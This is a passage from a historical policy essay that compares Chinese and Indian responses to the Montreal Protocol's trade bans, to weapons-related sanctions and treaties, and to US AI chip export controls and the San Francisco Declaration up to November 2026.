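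India could have ended most of these restrictions by joining the nuclear treaty and opening all its nuclear plants to inspection. In that respect the suppliers' controls were closer to the ozone ban than the missile sanctions were. But India would have had to give up the option of having nuclear weapons, which the five recognized nuclear powers kept indefinitely. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had begun with a similar inequality in CFC allowances, but the phase-out agreed in London in 1990 removed it.

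China had also attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory in the treaty's early decades, but it joined in March 1992, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, nine months after it joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty covered the same technology for China and India, and hardly any technology has more military value. But China joined as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, while India, which could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, stayed outside.

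### China after June 1989

China faced broader sanctions than India. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales to China and the European Community imposed an arms embargo. In February 1990 Congress wrote the American measures into law and added restrictions on satellites, police equipment and nuclear cooperation. The president could lift them by reporting progress on political reform in China or by deciding that the national interest required it.

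China could not end these measures by joining an agreement or changing its policy on arms, because they punished what the government had done at home. In November 1989 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, told the former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere that Western countries were waging a third world war without gunsmoke, meaning that they wanted to turn socialist countries capitalist by peaceful means. Deng was describing Western policy as a whole rather than the arms embargo, but he plainly did not see that policy as a set of rules whose terms China might improve.

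In June 1991, the month China joined the ozone treaty, the United States also sanctioned two Chinese state companies over missile technology for Pakistan. It waived the sanctions in March 1992 after China promised to follow the MTCR guidelines. When the United States imposed new sanctions over Pakistan in August 1993, Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, called them naked hegemonism and said that China would have to reconsider its promise.

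Washington could lift these sanctions if China changed its exports, and it did lift the first set, so they were coercion more than containment. China still described them as an abuse of American power. It had no say in the guidelines or in whether it had broken them. China later applied to join the MTCR, but according to a research paper published by the UK government, the members had not invited it in.

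China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, while it was under sanctions from the United States and much of Western Europe and its leader was accusing them of trying to overturn its political system. The same governments were the main sponsors of the ozone treaty and the largest contributors to its fund. Relations between China and the West were hostile, but there was no sign that Chinese officials connected the hostility with CFCs.

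### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Montreal Protocol and the missile sanctions differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more useful because it deals with weapons but, like the Montreal Protocol, is open to any state and restricts trade with non-members.

The Convention bans chemical weapons for every member and requires those that have them to destroy them. It divides the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the agents and ingredients most closely associated with weapons, which have almost no other use. WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains that a member may transfer these only to another member. The *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*, as published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), adds that a member may hold no more than one tonne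 of them for permitted purposes such as medical research.

The ban on selling Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members has almost no effect on an ordinary chemical industry, because there is so little legitimate trade in them. Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses, and members had to stop trading them with non-members three years after the treaty took effect. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and members must obtain an assurance from non-member buyers about how the chemicals will be used. Because the Schedule 2 ban took effect later, the pressure on non-members grew over time, much as it did under Article 4.

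China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature, and India signed the next day. India ratified it on 3 September 1996, and China on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. These dates come from a copy of the United Nations treaty record.

Both countries gave up something of military value under the Chemical Weapons Convention. India declared 1,044 tons of sulphur mustard in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009, according to NTI's *India Chemical Overview*. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that China declared a small past weapons programme, which it said it had dismantled, and that international inspectors have since visited more than 300 times. The Convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund or ten-year delay.

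China did have security worries about the treaty. Its declarations at signature and ratification both warned against abuse of "challenge inspections", which members can demand at short notice. The second said China firmly opposed any abuse that endangered its "sovereignty and security". China is not known to have used such language about the ozone treaty. But it raised the worry while joining the weapons treaty, and neither declaration attacked the restrictions on trade with non-members.

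China's complaint about trade concerned the separate rules of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among mostly Western states. Since 1985 the group had coordinated its members' licensing of chemicals that could help to make weapons. It lists some items that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not, and its members can refuse to sell even to a country that has joined and obeyed the Convention. Joining therefore gave China no assurance of access to these goods.

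When China signed the Convention, it declared that "all export controls inconsistent with the Convention should be abolished". In 1997 it said only that the Convention should become the effective legal basis for trade in chemicals among its members. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records and dates both declarations. Other countries were blunter in 1997. Pakistan said that inconsistent controls must be abolished, and Iran wanted "exclusive and non-transparent regimes" disbanded.

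India made no declaration, and the evidence that it objected is thinner. IDSA (2011), published by a defence think tank in New Delhi, describes an assumption that the Australia Group would cease to exist once the Convention was working, but says the group "reinvented itself" instead. This is an analyst's view from fourteen years later, though it fits India's long-standing criticism of supplier groups.

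The Australia Group had encouraged that assumption. In August 1992 its members told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments were completing the Convention, that they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied. In November, according to Hansard (1992), a British minister repeated the promise of a review but added that Britain would seek to keep effective controls. By late 1994 the group was arguing that its licensing was consistent with the Convention and also fulfilled the duty of the Convention's members never to help anyone make chemical weapons.

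Both sides had a reasonable argument. A member of the Convention might cheat, and an exporter that suspects cheating does not want to wait for inspectors to prove it. But if suppliers can still refuse a member on their own judgement, joining the Convention is worth less, and states that complied in good faith have reason to feel misled. India resolved the problem for itself by joining the group in January 2018. China remained outside, and in a December 2021 white paper its government still objected to the use of export-control arrangements for "discrimination and exclusion".

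### Which differences go with the reaction

The table sets the weapons-related cases beside the ozone ban.

| Restriction | Military value of the goods | Who set the rule | Could the target end it by joining? | Compensation | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol ban on trade with non-members | Low | Treaty open to all states | Yes | Fund and ten-year delay | Both called the terms unfair, won changes and joined |
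| US missile sanctions on India, 1992 | Disputed for the engines, high for missiles | US law, using a suppliers' group's guidelines | No, it had to give up the technology | None | Members of parliament alleged suppression; ministers expressed regret |
| Nuclear suppliers' controls on India | High | Suppliers' group | Mostly, by renouncing nuclear weapons | Access to civilian nuclear trade | India called the underlying treaty unequal and stayed out |
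| Western sanctions on China after June 1989 | High for arms | US and European governments | No | None | Deng alleged a campaign against socialism |
| US missile sanctions on China, 1991 and 1993 | High | US law, using a suppliers' group's guidelines | No, but promises about exports won a waiver | None | China alleged hegemonism in 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention limits on trade with non-members | High for Schedule 1 | Treaty open to all states | Yes | None | Both joined; China warned against abuse of inspections |
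| Australia Group controls | High for some uses | Suppliers' group | Not by joining the Convention | None | China wanted inconsistent controls abolished |

Military value alone does not predict how a government reacted. The clearest evidence is in the last two rows, which cover overlapping chemicals in the same years. The Chinese government accepted one set of restrictions and objected to the other. Trade measures on civilian goods could also provoke anger. In the same weeks as the rocket dispute, Indian members of parliament denounced a US decision to withdraw duty-free treatment from Indian chemicals and medicines, and treated it as part of the same pressure.

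Compensation also does little to explain which controls China and India saw as containment. Only the ozone treaty paid developing countries to comply, yet both governments also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Replacing CFCs would be expensive for India's refrigerator makers and China's chemical plants, while the Convention required little of civilian industry beyond paperwork and inspections. Payment seems to have mattered where joining was expensive, rather than protecting treaties in general from charges of containment.

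How China and India reacted to a restriction corresponds more closely to whether they could end it by joining a treaty on acceptable terms. Both joined the two treaties that allowed this, and they complained most bitterly about measures that others could keep in place at their own discretion. The terms matter as well as the chance to join, since India could have joined the nuclear treaty at any time but refused.

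Several other conditions vary along with open membership, and seven cases involving two countries are too few to separate their effects. China and India helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and rewrite the Montreal Protocol, but had no part in writing the suppliers' guidelines. Both treaties also required the powerful states to give up the goods themselves. The United States had to end its own use of CFCs and destroy its chemical weapons, but it kept its rockets and nuclear weapons. Either a role in writing the rules or the shared sacrifice could explain the milder reaction to the two treaties just as well as open membership does.

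The timing also differed. The missile sanctions and arms embargoes took effect against China and India. The ozone ban had barely affected either country before it joined, and the Convention's trade limits on non-members never applied to them. Governments may simply complain more about penalties already imposed on them than about penalties they can still avoid.

Military value may still matter indirectly. Suppliers of missile and nuclear technology kept control of export decisions because they feared that a buyer might misuse the goods, even after promising not to. Nobody had that fear about refrigerants, so the sponsors of the ozone treaty could safely admit any state that asked and even help it make the substitutes.

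## 1993 to 2026: complaints about the trade measures after joining

India resumed complaining about the Montreal Protocol within months of joining it, and was still complaining in 2006, when its prime minister criticised the use of trade restrictions to enforce the treaty. In between, it complained mostly about money, technology and its right to sell CFCs to other developing countries. China said much less, although for years it did not accept the amendments that controlled several newer chemicals. No minister of either country is known to have called the trade measures an attempt to hold the country back.

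### India's demands in 1992

Rich countries wanted to change the terms almost as soon as India had accepted them. *Indian report will stir up Copenhagen meet*, a Down To Earth magazine article published shortly before the members' meeting of November 1992, describes their proposals. Several countries, including the United States, wanted to end CFC use by 1995 instead of 2000. Several wanted developing countries to end theirs by 2005 instead of 2010. Some also wanted to replace the Multilateral Fund with a World Bank facility.

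India prepared for the meeting with a study by a government task force under N. R. Krishnan. The task force called the treaty's per-person limits arbitrary and proposed that after 2000 every country should get an allowance proportional to its population. Each developing country would choose its own mix of chemicals within the existing ceiling of 0.3 kilograms a person. The task force estimated that switching would cost $1.4 billion to $2.45 billion, and expected consumers to bear 80 to 85 per cent of that by scrapping equipment such as refrigerators.

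The task force's best argument was that Indian firms might have to pay for two conversions. The cheapest substitute for CFCs in refrigeration was HCFC-22, but members were already planning to restrict it because it also damages ozone, though less than CFCs do. The task force asked for five more years before giving up CFCs, or the right to use HCFC-22 until 2040.

Its comparison with the United States was much weaker. It predicted that Americans would use 2.2 million tonnes of the two main CFCs by 2000. That is about six times the OECD's figure for all American use of CFCs and halons in 1986, and the United States had promised to stop using CFCs by 2000. The prediction makes sense only as a total over many years.

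None of the demands the magazine lists concerned the ban on trade with non-members. India was now a member, so the ban no longer threatened it.

### Kamal Nath in Copenhagen

The members met in Copenhagen from 23 to 25 November 1992 and elected Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, president of the meeting. He told them that the Protocol "continues within a framework of inequity", according to India Environment Portal's *The world in his pocket* (1993). Nath objected that rich countries were giving developing countries money and technology as aid, when they owed it for the damage they had done. Z. A. Ansari had made the same argument in London in 1989, before the fund existed.

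India and its allies kept most of what they had won in London. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) shows that the members made the fund permanent, gave it $113.34 million for 1993 and promised between $340 million and $500 million for the next three years. They also adopted faster cuts, but many developing countries insisted that these should not apply to them automatically before a review in 1995. The deadline for developing countries to phase out CFCs remained 2010. In 1995 the members set 2016 as the start of developing countries' limits on HCFCs, which partly met India's concern about having to switch chemicals twice, but in 2007 they brought the date forward to 2013.

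Some Indian officials were uneasy about the precedent they had helped to set. In 1993, a senior environment official told the magazine that India had accepted the principle of environmental trade sanctions in the Protocol, and asked, "Who knows when these may be used unilaterally?" He worried that Western countries would punish developing countries for how they used their natural resources. Anwar-ul Hoda, India's special representative to the world trade talks, saw no reason to panic. The article also reports that diplomats from developing countries wondered whether environmental internationalism might become a "ruse for intervention" in their development. That is close to a suspicion of containment, but it was about environmental diplomacy in general, and the article names no official who held it.

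### The fight over Indian exports in 1995

The most serious trade dispute after India joined was about sales between members. Rich countries were phasing out CFCs at home but could still make some for developing countries' "basic domestic needs". Indian companies wanted to sell to those countries too. In May 1995, at a meeting in Nairobi, rich countries proposed a narrower definition of the phrase that would have stopped India from supplying developing countries without their own CFC plants. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) says that Australia made the proposal and that the United States, Canada, South Africa and the European Union supported it.

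Before the next meeting in July, Nath wrote to rich countries, developing countries and the importers. According to Down To Earth's *Protocol prattles* (1995), he accused the rich countries of trying to secure markets for their own companies and called the proposal a "blatantly partisan attempt". The rich countries argued that exports from developing countries would slow the phase-out in the countries that bought them, an argument Nath called absurd.

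Their concern had some basis. By 1997 India had licensed plants able to make about 32,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, more than twice its 1989 capacity, but it was making less than 20,000. Cheap Indian CFCs could have given importers a reason to put off switching. CFCs from Europe or America would have had the same effect, but the proposal did not restrict those sales, so Nath had good grounds to suspect a commercial motive.

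An unnamed diplomat from a developing country blamed India's negotiators for failing to protect its exporters. The restriction had apparently not taken effect by 1997, when the same magazine still warned that any limit on CFC exports would hurt India.

This dispute also showed that, although joining protected India from the ban on trade with non-members, other members could still try to change the rules on trade between members.

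### Money and technology that fell short

India had expected the fund to pay most of its costs. The table compares three estimates of those costs with the money India had obtained.

| Date and source | Estimated cost to India | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995, Down To Earth | $2 billion | Just over $10 million |
| 1997, Khosla | $1.6 billion | $24 million approved, $18 million received |
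| June 1997, Down To Earth, citing the environment ministry for the fund's money | About $1 billion | $43 million, of which $30 million had reached industry |

The two sets of figures for 1997 do not agree, perhaps because one is older. Even in the most favourable comparison, India's $43 million was little more than 4 per cent of its expected costs of $1 billion. However, those costs ran to 2010 and India did not have to freeze its CFC use until July 1999, so much of the money was not yet due.

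The complaint about technology is harder to answer. Down To Earth's *Widening the gap*, on the members' meeting of September 1997, reports that Saifuddin Soz, then India's environment minister, said the technology promised in London had still not arrived and warned that thousands of small businesses might close. The Indian environmentalist Ashok Khosla writes in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that Indian producers could not get a licence to make HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators, and without one they could not apply to the fund for the money to convert. A group of experts meeting at the World Bank had also suggested that new HFC-134a plants made no economic sense in countries that used less than 15,000 tons a year. India therefore faced having to buy substitutes instead of making them, as its ambassador in Finland had warned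 in 1989.

Khosla came closer than any Indian minister to alleging containment. He wrote that there was little hope if the environment went on serving as a "Trojan horse for the powerful to push their economic and political agendas". He also said that India's leaders felt unable to opt out of such an interdependent global economy, which is a complaint about coercion. But Khosla was not speaking for the government, and his Trojan horse remark also covered the climate and biodiversity treaties. In the same article, he called the Protocol a great achievement that would probably leave most countries better off. He wanted more money, better access to technology and more openness from rich countries.

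India kept to the treaty throughout. It stopped making and using CFCs on 1 August 2008, 17 months before the deadline, according to Core Sector Communique's *Universal Participation* (2009).

### Manmohan Singh's speech of 2 November 2006

India's most direct attack on the trade measures came fourteen years after it joined, in Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's speech opening the ministers' session at the eighteenth meeting of the protocol's members in New Delhi on 2 November 2006. Ashoka University keeps the official text, *Address at the High level Segment of the 18th Meeting of Parties* (2006), among the papers Singh donated.

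Singh called a provision allowing trade restrictions to ensure compliance "a source of concern", according to Reuters' *Indian PM Slams Ozone Pact over Trade Sanctions*. He said such restrictions might harm economic growth and the fight against poverty. Rediff's *PM against trade curbs in Montreal Protocol* (2006) reports that he thought countries should keep their environmental commitments but that trade restrictions were "not advisable" as a way to enforce them. He asked members to be "more creative and less adversarial".

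Reuters took him to mean the ban on trade with non-members. He may also have meant measures against members that broke the rules. In 1997 the members had considered banning imports of newly made chemicals from countries that were not complying, and had agreed to ban trade with members that did not set up a licensing system. According to Down To Earth, India had always opposed such trade measures because they restricted developing countries' exports.

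Singh mainly suspected protectionism. "Let us not seek trade advantages through the instrument of environmental treaties," he said, because this would cancel what developing countries had gained at the World Trade Organization (WTO). He also repeated the complaint about technology. Oneindia's *Don't seek trade gains through environ pacts* (2006) reports him saying that India could buy equipment, but that learning to make and improve it had hardly happened.

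He did not accuse anyone of trying to weaken India. In the same speech he praised the treaty's success and described India's progress in carrying it out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 November 2006* (2006).

His government did not follow up on the speech. Six weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether India had objected at the meeting to the use of trade measures. Namo Narain Meena, the junior environment minister, replied "No, Sir" in a written answer (Lok Sabha, *Montreal Protocol*, 2006). Meena had spoken at the same session, straight after Singh. He may have meant that India had made no formal objection in the negotiations. If so, the speech was a statement of principle, and India did not try to have the provision removed.

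Neither India nor any other government has ever brought a WTO case against the Protocol's trade measures. Few had a reason to, since a complaint would have to come from a country the measures had hurt, and every member of the United Nations had joined the Protocol by 2009.

### China and the later amendments

China had accepted the London Amendment within a year, but it took much longer over the next three, and until it accepted them it could count as a non-member for the chemicals they controlled. UNEP gives the dates:

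- China accepted the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, on 22 April 2003.
- It accepted the Montreal Amendment of 1997 and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 on 19 May 2010.

The Montreal Amendment required members to stop trading methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. The American rule enforcing this was due to take effect on 23 October 2003, according to EPA (2003), a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency. China had accepted the Copenhagen Amendment six months earlier, so it escaped the American ban, though other members may have stopped the trade sooner.

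HCFCs were a bigger problem because China made and exported them. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their use, and the Beijing Amendment limited their production and banned trade in them with non-members. From 2003 China had accepted the first but not the second, and members disagreed about whether that made it a non-member. UNEP (2003) collected their views. The European Community argued that a country had to accept both amendments to count as a member, which would have required members to stop buying China's HCFCs in January 2004. Japan, South Korea and Brazil thought the first was enough. Argentina would have treated such a country as a non-member only for its exports, and would not have treated a developing country that way until 2016, when developing countries' own limits were then due to begin.

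The members chose a lenient rule for developing countries. According to a US government list, *Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2005), American companies could trade HCFCs with any developing country until 2016, regardless of which amendments it had ratified. After that, the country would need to have accepted both amendments. In 2007 the members moved the start of developing countries' limits forward to 2013, but China accepted the Beijing Amendment more than two years before the new date.

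The members had eased a ban in this way before. In 1992, as the ban on exports to non-members approached, they provisionally exempted non-members that could show they were following the treaty's rules, and named Colombia as one. The exemption had looked unhelpful to developing countries in the 1987 text, but it proved useful to at least one of them. Members that wanted to shut other countries out would hardly have eased the bans just before they took effect.

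China is not known to have protested about any of this. It was not among the nine members that sent UNEP comments on the HCFC question in 2003, and there is no known official explanation for its delays in accepting the amendments. It seems to have treated the trade bans as deadlines, accepting each amendment late but before the ban could do it much harm.

China also had less reason than India to complain about money. It was already the fund's largest recipient in 1997, and by the end of 2025 the fund had approved $1.58 billion for it.

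### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, some thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide.

At a members' meeting in 2013, India opposed even putting HFCs on the agenda, with support from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, as Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol* reports. In Kigali, India obtained a later schedule for phasing down HFCs than China and most other developing countries.

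| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Years that set the baseline | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
| Final level | 80% below baseline in 2045 | 85% below baseline in 2047 |

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called the agreement "fair, equitable and ambitious", according to his official website, PMIndia. He also said it would help countries like India to obtain and develop cleaner technology. The later dates helped to answer India's old complaint, made in the 1992 study, that the treaty treated all developing countries alike.

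The Kigali Amendment has its own trade ban. From 1 January 2033, members may not trade HFCs with countries that have not accepted the Amendment. China accepted it on 17 June 2021 and India on 27 September 2021. Both dates are more than eleven years before the ban begins, so the ban is very unlikely to have determined when they joined. The United States accepted the Amendment later, in October 2022.

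China now enforces the Protocol's trade rules at its ports. It began requiring licences for HFC imports and exports on 1 November 2021, six weeks before the Amendment's deadline, according to UNEP's *China implements HFC import and export licensing system* (2021). UNEP lists 16 illegal shipments of HFCs and HCFCs that Chinese customs caught between 2019 and 2023. The penalties were light. One company that hid 1.5 tonnes of HCFC-22 among sponge mats bound for Uzbekistan had the chemical confiscated and paid a fine of 700 yuan, about $100.

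As of December 2026, the Amendment is in force, but its trade ban is still six years away. China has been under the freeze since 2024. India is finishing the last of its three baseline years, which have given it an incentive to use more, as the original treaty did in the mid-1990s. According to IANS's *India highlights commitment to Montreal protocol at OEWG48*, India's delegates at a July 2026 working group again spoke of the difficulties that developing countries face as the cuts approach, and asked for long-term strategies that go beyond "mere compliance".

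## 2022 to December 2026: AI chip controls, draft treaties and the replies of China and India

The trade restrictions that China faces over AI come from the United States, not from a treaty. Since October 2022 the US government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' use of them abroad. China called the new rule "typical economic coercion". Indian members of parliament had denounced American controls on rocket technology in 1992, but by late 2026 India had joined a US-led group that wants to reduce the world's dependence on China.

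### AI chips and the first US controls

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies link thousands of them together to train a large AI model, and need many more to run the model for its users. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with equipment that only a few countries can supply. A government that controls any of these steps can restrict supply far beyond its borders.

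The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The controls covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the rules a year later. They therefore limited both what China could buy and what it could learn to make.

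The bureau tightened the controls again in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US rules on goods made abroad and added to the list of companies under special restrictions. Under such rules, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer can need an American licence if the manufacturer used American technology, even though neither company is American.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advises exporters, describes these controls in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as part of a geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for advanced AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes. This is the firm's interpretation, not official policy, but it fits the controls, which depend mainly on how powerful a chip is and where the buyer is based. A Chinese hospital or search engine could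 therefore have as much trouble getting the best chips as a weapons laboratory.

### A worldwide licensing plan and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to GAO, the US government's auditor, the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or until January 2026 for some requirements.

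The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, were in the middle tier, with limits on the total computing power each could import. India had objected for decades to a nuclear treaty that gave some countries permanent privileges, and the rule was another American list that left India out of the top group.

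The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply, and told officials not to enforce it. Industry and several US partners had protested. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, the government said in its announcement that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration was conceding a complaint about fairness, but to friendly countries. Kharon found that the guidance published with the announcement was aimed more narrowly at China.

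In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for China. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The seller must also show that the sales will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen out prohibited users.

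These conditions made the controls less than a complete ban. But the conditions applied to the companies in each sale, and the Chinese government could not adopt any of them as a policy to buy on the same terms as everyone else. The limit also guaranteed that American users would get at least twice as many of each licensed chip as Chinese users.

Meanwhile the Commerce Department was working on another worldwide licensing system. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that tied licensing to the computing capacity a buyer planned to build and treated up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors as a fairly modest shipment. The draft went to other government departments in late February 2026 and disappeared from the official tracking system in March. A US official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

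Within fourteen months, the United States issued one worldwide scheme, dropped it, relaxed some controls on China, and drafted and withdrew a second worldwide scheme. Foreign governments had little basis for predicting what rules they would face in two years.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand, where its engineers used them over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains why this was legal. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, because no goods or software changed hands, and it repeated this view in 2014.

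On 15 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule to close this gap, and the rule took effect four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as making sure that companies cannot use data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI in general.)

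The main new control applies to chips anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo. China has been under one since 1989. A firm registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

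The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A Malaysian data centre that rented 600 H100s (about 9.5 million units) to Chinese companies would stay below the threshold, but if it rented them 800 (about 12.6 million), its suppliers would need a licence. They would still need one if the 800 were split between two sites that worked together as a single system. The threshold is low compared with the largest AI data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

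Morrison Foerster points out that a data centre that bought its chips for local customers may also need a licence if it later starts renting a large share of them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm says the bureau also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014.

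Under a second part of the rule, companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the bureau sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, even if neither has ever had a Chinese customer.

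The third part covers factories that make advanced chips designed by other companies. They must presume that a design is for a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer lacks US approval. Which options a factory loses depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the controls by designing its own chip and having a foreign factory make it.

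The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had stopped enforcing it.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it had not written the rule, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The bureau did not mention in the announcement anything that China could do to have the rule lifted.

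### "Typical economic coercion"

China replied on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United States had overstretched the idea of national security and abused its export controls. He accused it of interfering in trade between China and other countries and of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". He called such practices "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to people and companies in another.

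China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day "to firmly safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests". It also asked for talks. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the ministry thought the rule went against agreements between the two countries' leaders. President Xi Jinping was about to receive President Trump at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, and a truce that had lowered tariffs the year before was due to end in January. The ministry therefore had a reason to sound angry that week regardless of its view of the rule.

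Guo called the rule coercion, but the United States had not told China what it could do to end the controls. His charge that the United States was suppressing Chinese industry is more serious, because it amounts to an accusation of containment.

China's request for talks complicates this reading, because a government certain that it was being contained would have little to discuss. China evidently thought the United States might give up the rule in exchange for something else. It had some reason to think so, since Washington had relaxed its policy on chip sales only ten months earlier. But any concession China won would depend on a deal between two governments, which either could abandon.

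Chinese state media spoke openly of containment. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published on 24 November, argued that "attempts to contain China" underestimate its ability to innovate. It cited a June news agency report that US controls had sped up the growth of China's own chipmakers, and said that China would not surrender control of critical technologies. The article's immediate target, however, was a declaration that the United States and nine partners had signed in San Francisco on the date shown on the chip rule's announcement.

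### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI needs. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) dates its launch to 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, signed a declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the group's aim as reducing global dependence on China and reports that nine more parties joined in June 2026. That brought the total to 24, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

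Only ten of these countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The caption of a State Department photograph in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the same ten. A news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), also counts India among them. Some accounts give other lists, perhaps because they confuse the group's members with the declaration's signatories.

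The declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The sensitive technology includes goods, software and know-how whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" could give them a military advantage or economic leverage. The signatories promise to work together to protect both, and call for stronger enforcement of their own national rules. They also propose five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and security.

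The Pax Silica declaration leaves each government to decide what to restrict and from whom, so it does not create a common trade ban like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. Singapore was a founding member, but signing the declaration did not protect it from the American chip rule, which names Singapore as a country where buyers might pass chips on to China. Membership evidently gives a country no right to buy American chips without a licence.

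The signatories also said they wanted to address economic coercion, and two days later China accused the United States of the same offence. Each side now uses the term for the other's trade measures, so the term alone is a poor guide to what a measure does.

In response to the declaration, China's foreign ministry said that AI was a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs over it. A second article, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" is too strong for a document that has no trade ban. The complaint about exclusion is more justified, because a group that exists to reduce dependence on China offers China no obvious way to become a member in good standing. The ozone treaty,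 by contrast, was open to any state.

### India as a partner

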